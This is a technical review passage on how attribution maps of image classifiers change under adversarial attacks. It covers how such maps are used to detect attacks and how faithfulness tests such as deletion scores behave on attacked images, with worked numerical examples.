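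Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they usually highlight sensible parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this may be because a logit can behave like the logarithm of a density, a measure of how typical an image is for its class. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then show which pixel changes make the picture a more typical dog, rather than what makes the model choose "dog" over "cat".

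They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, by training one network to fit such a density better and another to fit it worse. In a test that deleted the pixels each map ranked as least important, the first network's maps beat those of an ordinary network, and the second network's maps were the worst. The order was the same when they used all the maps to explain one ordinary network, so the first network's advantage can't come only from greater robustness to deleted pixels. The network with the better fit was less accurate, at 72.2% compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. The experiment supports the density account, but it doesn't show why ordinary training would produce a good density.

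### Maps of the difference between two classes

A contrastive map explains why the model prefers one class $a$ to another class $b$ by dividing the logit difference $z_a - z_b$ among parts of the input. With CAM or Integrated Gradients, subtracting the map for $b$ from the map for $a$ gives the contrastive map and cancels anything that all logits share.

The contrastive map $C_i = R_i^{y} - R_i^{y'}$ compares the original class $y$ with the new class $y'$. Apart from the baseline constant, its values sum to the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $y'$. A successful attack changes this difference from positive to negative. In the example it goes from 2 to −4, so the total absolute change in the map is at least 6. If the constant is zero, the attacked map can't be a dimmer or brighter copy of the clean map, because multiplying by a positive number can't make a positive total negative.

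Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, build contrastive maps from HiResCAM. This variant of Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average, and its values sum to the logit if the last layer is linear and has no constant term. They prove that one can add any grid of numbers to the HiResCAM maps of all classes without changing the prediction that the maps add up to. The contrastive maps stay the same. They also determine the probability:

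$$p_a = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{-(z_a - z_b)}}$$

The values in each contrastive map sum to one difference $z_a - z_b$, so the full set of maps for class $a$ determines $p_a$, whereas a map of $z_a$ alone doesn't. Setpal and Liu conclude that contrastive maps are faithful, which is convincing for the last feature grid. But each cell of that grid can depend on a large part of the photo, so the pixels beneath a cell with a value of zero may still have had an influence.

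Another response is to replace the score that the map explains. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature grid can brighten a region of the CAM map or make it vanish, without changing the probabilities. The paper keeps the softmax layer for the prediction and trains a second output layer, in which each class has its own yes-or-no score, to produce the maps. This removes the freedom to change the map without changing the probabilities, but the maps then explain the second layer's scores. That would be a serious drawback for attacked images, because an attack on the softmax prediction may not change both sets of scores in the same way.

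With more than two classes, a contrastive map needs a rule for combining the competitors. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, apply Grad-CAM to the class's logit minus a summary of all the other logits, and try three summaries: the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. Up to a constant, the log-sum-exp version explains

$$z_c - \log\sum_{s\neq c} e^{z_s} = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

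This is the log-odds of the class. Its gradient is exactly Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, so the map includes the competition between classes. Unlike the gradient of the probability, it has no factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, so the map doesn't fade when the attack makes the model certain.

The maximum uses only the strongest competitor, so the maps for the two leading classes have the same values with opposite signs before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones. Using only the strongest competitor would be adequate in the albatross case, but it ignores a third class whose score is close behind.

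The mean version turned out to produce the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM on unmanipulated ImageNet networks, and Wang and Wang saw nearly the same thing on bird photos. They attribute it to positive and negative contributions cancelling among the 199 other classes. The zero-sum pattern in the logits would explain it more simply. If all $K$ logits sum to zero for every image, the other logits sum to $-z_c$, and subtracting their mean gives

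$$z_c + \frac{z_c}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,z_c$$

For 200 classes, this is the original logit times 1.005, so on a standard network a logit map may already be a contrast with the average class. An attack moves the image towards one competing class, but a contrast with the average of hundreds of classes barely depends on which one.

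## How maps for the original and new class look after an attack

A comparison of attribution maps before and after an attack involves four maps: the clean and the attacked image each have one for the original class and one for the new class. Papers don't always compare the same two, and much of their disagreement comes from that choice. If the maps are complete and the constant term is zero, the running example gives these totals:

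| Explained class | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (original class) | 5 | 2 |
| Cat (new class) | 3 | 6 |

Along each row, only the image changes, not the explained class, and the total changes by 3 in both rows. But many papers show the diagonal, which has the map for whichever class the model predicts. Here, those are the dog map of the clean photo, with a total of 5, and the cat map of the attacked one, with a total of 6. The predicted class always has the highest logit, so the diagonal compares the maps of two high-scoring classes and can easily look unchanged.

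The attacks in this section only try to change the classifier's answer and ignore the map.

### Suppression and promotion

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured what each part of a perturbation does to the two classes. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), they divide the attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, restore the clean pixels in one square at a time and record both logits. If $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation inside square $G$, the two effects are

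$$d_G^{y} = z_y(x+\delta-\delta_G) - z_y(x+\delta), \qquad d_G^{y'} = z_{y'}(x+\delta) - z_{y'}(x+\delta-\delta_G)$$

The first is how much the square suppresses the original class, and the second is how much it promotes the new one. A tiny positive number replaces any negative value. The promotion-suppression ratio is then

$$r_G = \log_2\frac{d_G^{y'}}{d_G^{y}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that promotion is more than twice as large as suppression, and a ratio below −1 means the reverse. Xu and colleagues call everything in between balanced. In the running example, where the attacked image has logits of 2 for dog and 6 for cat, three squares might look like this:

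| Square restored | Dog logit | Cat logit | Suppression of dog | Promotion of cat | Ratio | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 2.4 | 6 → 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 | Suppression |
| B | 2 → 2.1 | 6 → 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | Promotion |
| C | 2 → 2.3 | 6 → 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Balanced |

Xu and colleagues studied 5,000 adversarial examples from four targeted attacks on two ImageNet networks, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. The attacks were an iterative version of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and two variants of Carlini-Wagner that change fewer pixels. The sparser variant, the structured attack, concentrates its changes in groups of neighbouring pixels.

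In one example from Xu and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the classifier's label for a photo from "badger" to "computer", and most squares promoted "computer". The strongest region of the class activation map for "badger" faded, while the region that the "computer" map had highlighted on the clean photo became stronger. In their other examples, the suppressing squares mostly matched the clean map for the original class, and the promoting squares mostly matched the attacked map for the new class. Balanced squares were common where the two highlighted regions overlapped. When they attacked the same photo of a Japanese spaniel with different target classes, the promoting squares moved.

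They also measured the overlap between the perturbation and the map. They divided the Euclidean length of the perturbation within the 30% of positions with the highest map values by its total length. A perturbation of equal strength everywhere would score $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, for any map. The structured attack had the highest overlap and iterative FGSM the lowest, with similar results for CAM, RISE and a variant of Grad-CAM. The low score for iterative FGSM is weak evidence about the maps, since that attack changes nearly every pixel.

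Restricting the attack to certain pixels gives stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues first allowed changes only in the squares with the largest combined effect on the two logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack on the ResNet still succeeded every time, although it changed 8% of the colour values instead of nearly all of them. The Euclidean length of its perturbation grew only from 0.70 to 0.73. Next they allowed changes only where the clean image's map for the original class had high values. In the example they show, where the attack changes the classification from "flatworm" to "knot", it needed a much larger perturbation. Their explanation is that the attack also has to raise the score for "knot", and the pixels that do this best lie elsewhere.

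A weakness of the labels "suppression" and "promotion" is that they depend on individual logits. Suppose the network also added the same number to every logit, and restoring square A lowered that number by 0.3. The dog logit would then go from 2 to 2.1 and the cat logit from 6 to 5.6. The ratio would change from −2 to +2, turning a suppressing square into a promoting one, although the added number doesn't affect any probability. The combined effect would still be 0.5, because it is the change in the difference between the two logits. On ordinary networks, where the logits sum to nearly zero, the ratio is not arbitrary, but the combined effect is more reliable.

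These results may not fully apply to untargeted attacks. "Badger" and "computer" depend on different visual features, so the attack has to create evidence for a class that had almost none. An untargeted attack more often changes the prediction to a related class, such as another breed of dog. The maps for the original and new class would then probably highlight the same animal, and balanced squares should be more common.

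Xu and colleagues used untargeted PGD in a separate experiment on the network's internal feature maps. The feature maps that changed most under attack tended to respond to a nameable concept, such as a lamp or an airplane. Switching off ten of them raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 41.7% to 60.1%, while switching off ten at random made almost no difference.

### Maps that look the same before and after

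Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked VGG16 on ImageNet photos with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and drew maps for the predicted class with several methods. For every method except their own, the maps looked the same for the clean and attacked images.

They argue that a map should change when the decision does, because it is supposed to explain the decision. They acknowledge that one could see a map that doesn't change as a strength, since it still highlights the object in an attacked photo.

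Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*. An attack changed the prediction for a photo of a red-winged blackbird to "red-faced cormorant", but the two saliency maps looked much alike. They also predicted visual attributes from the network's features. The value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head" rose, which fits the wrong class, so the features had changed in a meaningful way that the saliency maps didn't show. However, this is only one photo, and in both papers the similarity of the maps was judged by eye.

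Gu and Tresp worked mainly with guided backpropagation, the variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals. To see whether its maps differ between classes, they took photos that contain several labelled objects and compared the maps for two of the correct classes. The two maps were zero at almost the same pixels, but their average values differed by 0% to 80% of the larger average. At 80%, one average is five times the other. Maps are usually rescaled for display, which hides this difference.

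Their remedy is to divide each map by its own total, separately for each colour channel, subtract one class's map from the other's and keep the positive part:

$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{R_i^{a}}{\sum_j R_j^{a}} - \frac{R_i^{b}}{\sum_j R_j^{b}}\Big)$$

Suppose the maps for two classes have the values 8, 6, 2 and 3, 4, 1. Dividing each map by its total gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375, 0.5, 0.125. After subtraction, only the first pixel remains for the first class and only the second pixel for the second class. The third pixel cancels because it has the same share of both maps.

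With this method, the maps of clean and attacked photos did look different. For a photo of a vulture, the map highlighted the head when the attack failed and the wings when it succeeded in changing the prediction to "kite".

The subtraction, however, shows a difference in pattern, not the difference in size that Gu and Tresp measured. Dividing each map by its total removes any difference in size, so subtracting a map with the values 4, 3, 1 from one with the values 8, 6, 2 would then leave zero everywhere.

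Gu and Tresp also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the wrong answer. They altered the pixels of Carlini-Wagner examples in the order given by each map and measured how often VGG16 then classified the images correctly. Accuracy recovered more with the subtracted maps than with the others, then fell once too many pixels had been altered for the real object to be recognisable. Carlini-Wagner examples usually lie close to a decision boundary, so almost any disturbance might restore some correct answers. The subtracted maps' advantage over the others is therefore better evidence that the highlighted pixels mattered than the recovery itself. Gu and Tresp don't propose this as a defence, and they assume that the attacker doesn't know their method.

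### Single-pixel attacks and PGD

The type of attack also affects the map. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared PGD with Pixel Attack, which changes one or a few pixels strongly and needs no gradients. They drew guided-backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their Grad-CAM results cover both rows and the diagonal:

| Explained class | After PGD | After Pixel Attack |
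|---|---|---|
| Original class, both images | Strongly distorted | Almost unchanged |
| New class, both images | Becomes similar to the original class's clean map | Moves towards the altered pixels or away from them |
| Predicted class (the diagonal) | Stays in the same region | Moves towards the altered pixels or away from them |

After PGD, the guided-backpropagation maps for both classes became more diffuse around the object. After Pixel Attack, the map for the new class concentrated on the altered pixels, while the map for the original class barely changed.

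This comparison is again visual, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. But the PGD column shows how Xu and colleagues and Gu and Tresp can both be right. Each class's map changes, as one would expect for complete maps from the lower bound on their combined change, but the new class's map ends up where the original class's map was before the attack. Someone who looks only at the predicted class therefore sees the same region highlighted before and after the attack.

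The maps also depend on the attribution method. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class, so it shows little change when the predicted class changes. CAM uses separate weights for each class, but even a class-specific map leaves out the competing classes. Piland and colleagues warn that standard CAM methods may miss regions where a perturbation raises a wrong class's logit.

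### The effect of rescaling

Rescaling each map to its own maximum can hide a drop in its total. Xu and colleagues avoided this in the badger example by dividing all four maps by the largest value among them, which kept the fading of the badger map visible. Scaling each map separately would have hidden part of that fading.

Rescaling can also make unchanged pixels look less important. Suppose a map has the values 4, 3 and 2, and an attack raises the first to 12 without affecting the others. The rescaled values change from 1, 0.75 and 0.5 to 1, 0.25 and 0.17, so the second and third pixels seem to have lost two thirds of their importance. An attack that strongly changes a single pixel could easily have this effect.

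A shared scale also has a drawback, because the new class's map on the clean image may be so weak that it looks blank. Showing the rescaled map with its total would avoid both problems.

### Recent results for CLIP and tabular data

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) compared maps for CLIP that show how similar each image patch is to the text for a class. They took the highest-scoring patches before and after an attack and measured the overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. After untargeted FGSM and PGD attacks, the overlap was about 0.06 on one version of CLIP and 0.18 to 0.20 on a larger one. After targeted versions of the attacks, it was between 0.13 and 0.38.

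An overlap of 0.06 is very low. The smaller model's results are consistent with sets of nine patches out of 49, so this value would mean that the two sets shared one patch. Two random sets would share between one and two on average. But each model was tested on only one image, and the attacks could change every pixel by up to 128/255, half the full range. Changes that large visibly damage the image, so the result provides little evidence about small perturbations.

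*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes FGSM and PGD attacks on small neural networks that use tabular data to detect phishing links and network intrusions. The explanations are SHAP values. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect on the score as features are added in different orders. The SHAP values changed more as the attack got stronger, and most of the change was in a few features. For phishing, these included the length of the web address and the percentage of suspicious links.

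In that study, FGSM did more damage than PGD at the same limit, although PGD usually does more. The study's explanation is that FGSM pushes every feature to the limit, but a poorly tuned PGD attack could produce the same result. The choice of which class to explain also doesn't matter in the phishing task, because there are only two classes. One probability is 1 minus the other, so the map for "phishing" is the map for "legitimate" with the signs reversed.

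### Detecting attacks from the spread of a map

If attacks change attribution maps in a consistent way, a detector could use the map to recognise an attacked image. The detector has no clean version of the image to compare against, so it needs a property that distinguishes attacked maps from clean ones.

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measure the spread of the values in an explanation map. They make each map with the leave-one-out method, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. Their measure of spread is the interquartile range, the gap between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. On CIFAR-10, this range was larger for most adversarial examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack than for natural images.

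This may be partly because these examples are close to a decision boundary, where the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is large and a small change in the logits has a large effect on the probability. It would also explain why, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the detector fails against attacks that make the model confident of the wrong class.

To catch confident attacks, they also compute leave-one-out maps for neurons in the middle layers, where they expect some uncertainty to remain. A logistic regression, trained on 1,000 attacked images and their clean versions, combines the interquartile ranges from all these maps. The table shows the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

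| Attack | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% |
| Boundary (uses only the predicted label) | 0.997 | 92% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% |
| JSMA (changes a few selected pixels) | 0.981 | 46% |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacked images when false alarms have to be rare. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector had an AUC of 0.958 but caught only 7% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

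Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, tested a simpler version of this detector that measures only the spread of an Integrated Gradients map and needs no attacked images for training. They compared it with PASA, a detector of their own that adds random noise to an image and measures how far the logits and the Integrated Gradients map move. All the attacks were untargeted. These are the average AUCs:

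| Dataset and network | Spread of the map | PASA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.79 |

On ImageNet, the average AUCs for the spread of the map are near chance, but they hide large differences between attacks. For the ResNet, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.75 for FGSM and PGD, and between 0.15 and 0.18 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and an iterative FGSM attack without a random start. An AUC of 0.15 is still informative, since reversing the detector's rule would raise it to 0.85. If the detector treated a wide spread as suspicious, as the original does, the last two attacks made the maps less spread out than clean ones. In that case, a larger spread is not a general sign of an attack, although Yang and colleagues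 call the difference universal. Their detector used a different attribution method and several layers, so these results don't refute their numbers.

PASA's AUC also depends on the details of the attack. On the ImageNet ResNet with a limit of 8/255, it was 0.97 for PGD with 40 steps and 0.37 for the iterative attack with 10 steps and no random start. The attacks otherwise differ little, so the extra steps probably matter most. They would move the image further past the decision boundary, where noise has less effect on the logits. On CIFAR-10, noise changed the logits of attacked images less than those of clean ones, and stronger attacks made the change smaller still.

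The map may not add much to what PASA already learns from the logits. Bhusal and colleagues show that for a network with a single layer and weights $w$, Integrated Gradients with baseline $b$ has the closed form

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(b)\big]\,\frac{(x_i-b_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j-b_j)\,w_j}$$

where $F$ is the network's output. The bracket sets the total, and the fraction divides it among the pixels. They conclude that the sensitivity of the map to noise follows the sensitivity of the model. In a deep network the division among pixels can change in more complicated ways, so there the map could still contain extra information.

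### SHAP signatures and adaptive attacks

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, use SHAP values to measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to the score of every class, not just the predicted one. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image has a "signature" of 640 SHAP values. They then train a small neural network to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of attacked images.

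In one example, a targeted attack made the network classify a car as a cat. The signatures of genuine cars had five distinctive rows. The attacked car's signature kept two of them and also showed part of the pattern typical of cats. This resembles the suppression and promotion that Xu and colleagues found for image regions, but it involves neurons.

The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. Fidel and colleagues then left out one attack at a time during training and tested the detector on that attack. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on the digits, so the detector generalised well to unknown attacks. However, all the attacks targeted random classes, and an untargeted attack that ends in a related class might leave a less unusual mixture.

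It is also unclear how much the SHAP values contribute. With the network and the reference data fixed, the 64 activations completely determine the 640 SHAP values, so the signature can't contain any information that the activations don't, though it may be easier to learn from. The paper doesn't include the natural control, a detector trained on the activations alone.

There is little evidence on adaptive attacks. Bhusal and colleagues report that PASA remains competitive against an attacker who knows about it, and that controlling both the logits and the map requires more computation from the attacker. Fidel and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work and note that such attacks would be difficult because the SHAP computation is not differentiable.

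An attacker may not need to differentiate the signature, though. The activations determine the signature, so an attack that made the second-to-last layer respond as it does to a genuine cat photo would also produce a genuine cat's signature. Hosseini and colleagues defeated two detectors on CIFAR-10 in a similar way, by imitating normal logits. Imitating 64 activations with a small perturbation may be harder than imitating ten logits, but it requires only ordinary gradients.

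## Whether a map of an attacked input is faithful

An attack may make a classifier label a photo of a dog as "goose" while the attribution map still highlights the dog. The map could be judged good because it finds the dog despite the attack, or bad because it seems to explain "dog" when the model's answer is "goose".

A map of an attacked input can be judged on recovery or faithfulness. It achieves recovery if it still locates the original object, or the evidence for the original class. It is faithful, as before, if it identifies the pixels responsible for the explained score, here the score for "goose". The word "reliable" can refer to either standard.

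Locating the original object in an attacked image can help defend a classifier. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) replace random pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the object. To find the object in a photo that an attacker may have altered, they add up the CAM maps of the five highest-scoring classes with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the photo shows a dog but "goose" scores highest, followed by two breeds of dog, the sum probably still covers the dog. The summed map doesn't explain any single class's score, but this defense only needs it to locate the object.

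### When a map that stays on the dog is right

A map can stay on the object only because the method copies the image. In an example from *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), FGSM changed VGG-16's prediction for a panda photo to "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, a similar method, hardly changed. According to the paper, in both methods, different neurons in the first fully connected layer send nearly the same signal back to the pixels. The map is therefore roughly a filtered copy of the image, whichever class one explains, and a tiny perturbation hardly changes it.

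Such a map is stable but doesn't explain the new answer. Gu and Tresp dispute the claim that guided backpropagation contains no information about the class. The panda example is also only one photo. The change in the gradient map doesn't prove that the map is faithful, since a map can change and still be wrong.

But a map that stays on the dog can also be right, because the attack may act through the dog's own pixels. In this simplified example, each logit is the sum of contributions from three regions of the photo:

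| Region | Dog logit, clean | Dog logit, attacked | Goose logit, clean | Goose logit, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Body | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The attack acts mainly on the head. A faithful map of the goose score for the attacked photo gives the head 3, the body 2 and the grass 1, so it correctly highlights the dog. If the attack had acted mainly on the grass, a map that highlighted the head would be wrong.

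Nobody can tell these cases apart from the map alone. A better check is to restore the clean pixels in one region and record the scores, as Xu and colleagues did with small squares. Restoring the grass leaves the scores unchanged, but restoring the head lowers the goose logit from 6 to 3.5 and raises the dog logit from 2 to 5, so the classifier predicts "dog" again.

Even a faithful map doesn't isolate the attack's effect. The goose map assigns 2 of the 6 units to the body, but the attack added only 0.5 of those. If the clean photo is available, subtracting its goose map leaves the attack's contribution, which is 2.5 units at the head and 0.5 at the body.

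### The deletion test on an attacked image

Without the clean photo, the usual check is the deletion score. This test replaces regions of the image with a fill-in value, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and tracks the probability of one class. A smaller area under the resulting curve indicates a more faithful map. The predicted and correct classes are the same for a correctly classified clean image but differ for an attacked one, so for the latter it matters which class is tracked.

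In the example, the goose map removes the head, then the body, then the grass. Suppose a removed region contributes nothing to any logit, and a third class, "horse", gets 0.5 from each region. The probabilities are:

| Removed so far | Logits (dog, goose, horse) | Probability of "goose" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 6, 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Head | 3, 3, 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
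| Head and body | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Everything | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The deletion scores for three different orders are:

| Order of removal | Score when tracking "goose" | Score when tracking "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Goose map (head, body, grass) | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Dog map (body, grass, head) | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Goose map reversed (grass, body, head) | 0.84 | 0.07 |

The goose map scores best when we track "goose", as it should, but worst when we track "dog". Reversing the map then gives an excellent score for "dog". The probability of "dog" starts at 0.02, so an order scores well as long as it leaves the perturbed head in place.

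The probability of "dog" is still informative if we look for a rise instead of a fall. Removing the head raises it from 0.02 to 0.47, so the head contains much of what kept it low. Gu and Tresp's recovery test used this idea by counting how often the classifier returned to the correct answer.

### Edits that break the perturbation

In the example, removing one region doesn't affect what the others contribute. A real perturbation may depend on many pixels acting together, in which case an edit almost anywhere can break it. Prakash and colleagues replaced 100 random pixels, about 0.1% of the image, with random pixels from nearby. For images that had fooled ResNet-50, this restored the correct class in 74% of cases for FGSM, 88% for iterative FGSM, 91% for DeepFool and 93% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Of the clean images that the network had classified correctly, it still classified 97% correctly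 after the same edit.

A deletion test with steps of 1% changes ten times as many pixels in its first step. The probability of "goose" could therefore drop sharply in that step, whatever the map shows. Attacks that stop near the decision boundary should be the most fragile. The attackers in these experiments didn't know about the defence.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proposes detecting attacks by blackening the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients values and checking whether the label changes. On ImageNet, blackening the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 33% of clean photos, compared with 71% to 76% of photos attacked with FGSM or PGD, 95% with DeepFool and 97% with Carlini-Wagner.

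Jha and colleagues conclude that a small set of high-attribution pixels causes the wrong answer, but they don't report the effect of blackening the same number of randomly chosen pixels. In the pixel-replacement experiment, randomly editing a quarter as many pixels restored the correct class about as often, so Jha and colleagues' result may mostly reflect how fragile the perturbation is. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different fill-in values and attack settings.

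A random order is one possible control. Another is to run the test in both directions, as *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) does for vision transformers. It removes an image's 196 patches from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and subtracts the second area from the first. For the paper's own maps of clean ImageNet photos, the difference was 0.548 − 0.165, or about 0.38. If every edit destroyed the "goose" score, both areas would be small and their difference close to zero, so the collapse would not improve the map's result.

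### Fill-in values and the class of the map

The fill-in value also affects whether the original class returns. Prakash and colleagues varied it in their full defence, which denoises the image after replacing the 100 pixels. Average accuracy over six attacks was 84.6% with random pixels from a wide neighbourhood, 49.1% with the neighbourhood's mean value, and 44.3% with its minimum. These figures don't show whether the mean and the minimum left the perturbation intact or damaged the picture, and a deletion test has the same ambiguity.

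The problem exists without an attack too. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They compared three fill-in values with attention masking, which takes a patch out of the transformer's calculation without painting over it. These are the deletion scores for a random order and for the two best methods:

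| Removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Image's minimum value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best maps barely beat a random order, probably because such patches are unlike anything in the training data. With attention masking, the best maps beat a random order by a large margin. Which of the two leading methods scores higher depends on the fill-in value, but their confidence intervals always overlap.

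Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes to produce maps that aren't specific to any class. With these maps, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from joint first place to last. Grad-SAM, which weights the transformer's attention by gradients, hardly changed. Grad-CAM's advantage evidently depended on explaining one class, although the averaged maps also use absolute gradients, which may account for part of the effect.

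They mention the choice between tracking the predicted class and the correct class as another source of variation but don't test it. The choice could have mattered even without an attack, since the model was right on only 57% of the test scans.

### Recovering the original class

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, tested maps of attacked images with the deletion score $D$ and a preservation score $P$, which removes the least important pixels first, so a high value is good. They combine the two as

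$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac12\left(\frac1P + \frac{1}{1-D}\right)$$

so $R$ is high only if both scores are good. The attack was untargeted PGD with 40 steps. The table gives $R$ for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for a robust one, which learned from attacked images. The small limit is about 1.5% of the pixel range, and the large one about 21%.

| Method | Ordinary, small limit | Ordinary, large limit | Robust, small limit | Robust, large limit |
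|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradient maps over noisy copies) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| RelEx | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

RelEx is their own method. For each image, it learns a map $m$ with values between 0 and 1 by minimising

$$-\frac1n\sum_i \log p_c(m\odot x_i) + \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i\log\big(1-p_c((1-m)\odot x_i)\big)$$

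where the $x_i$ are 100 noisy copies of the image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the class recognisable in the part of the image that the map retains. The second keeps the map small, and the third makes the class unrecognisable in the rest.

The tracked class appears to be the original one, so $R$ measures recovery. This largely explains the values near zero. If the original class keeps almost no probability no matter which pixels one removes, $P$ and $D$ are both close to zero, and $R$ is about $2P$. With $P = 0.015$ and $D = 0.01$, $R$ is 0.03. A perfectly faithful map for the wrong class could get the same value. The other methods probably do better on the robust network because a small attack leaves the original class with more probability there.

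RelEx's high values should also be read with caution, because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. On clean images, its average deletion and preservation scores were 0.057 and 0.409, which combine to an $R$ of about 0.57, while Grad-CAM's combine to about 0.69. It would be odd if RelEx found the evidence for the original class much better after an attack had weakened it. The two tests may have started from different images, since Lim and colleagues seem to run the attacked-image test on images already multiplied by their maps. Alternatively, the mask may create evidence instead of finding it, because a mask with tens of thousands of free values can dim pixels in a pattern that raises a class's score, much as an attack does.

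Their experiment on CIFAR-10 makes this second explanation more plausible. They took 400 test images of class 8, which is "ship" in the usual numbering, and made a RelEx map for each of the ten classes, before and after untargeted PGD with a limit of 8/255. With or without the attack, the image multiplied by its map had a softmax score close to 1 for the class the map was made for. Lim and colleagues conclude that RelEx can extract evidence for any class if the image contains it, but a photo of a ship is unlikely to contain strong evidence for both "frog" and "horse". They also say that each explanation contains almost no evidence for other classes, but softmax guarantees low scores for the other classes once one score is close to 1.

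RelEx's maps were about as stable under attack as those of other methods, measured by the rank correlation between each method's maps of clean and attacked images. However, RelEx's maps recovered the original class far more often.

### Alternatives to removing pixels

Deletion and insertion can give opposite verdicts. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, applied both to six attribution methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Integrated Gradients came first by deletion and last by insertion, while Grad-CAM came last by deletion and first by insertion. They blame the replaced pixels and propose a test that replaces nothing. It adds the map $a$ to the image in small steps,

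$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

and counts a map as more faithful the faster accuracy falls.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best in this test, roughly as its design implies. If $a$ is the gradient of the loss, each step is a step of an ordinary untargeted attack, so maps that make good attacks score well. Grad-CAM came last on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but its values are never negative, so adding its map can only brighten pixels. Nielsen and colleagues also computed it at the first convolutional layer instead of the last. They didn't test attacked images, where adding a map could disrupt the perturbation, just as deleting pixels can.

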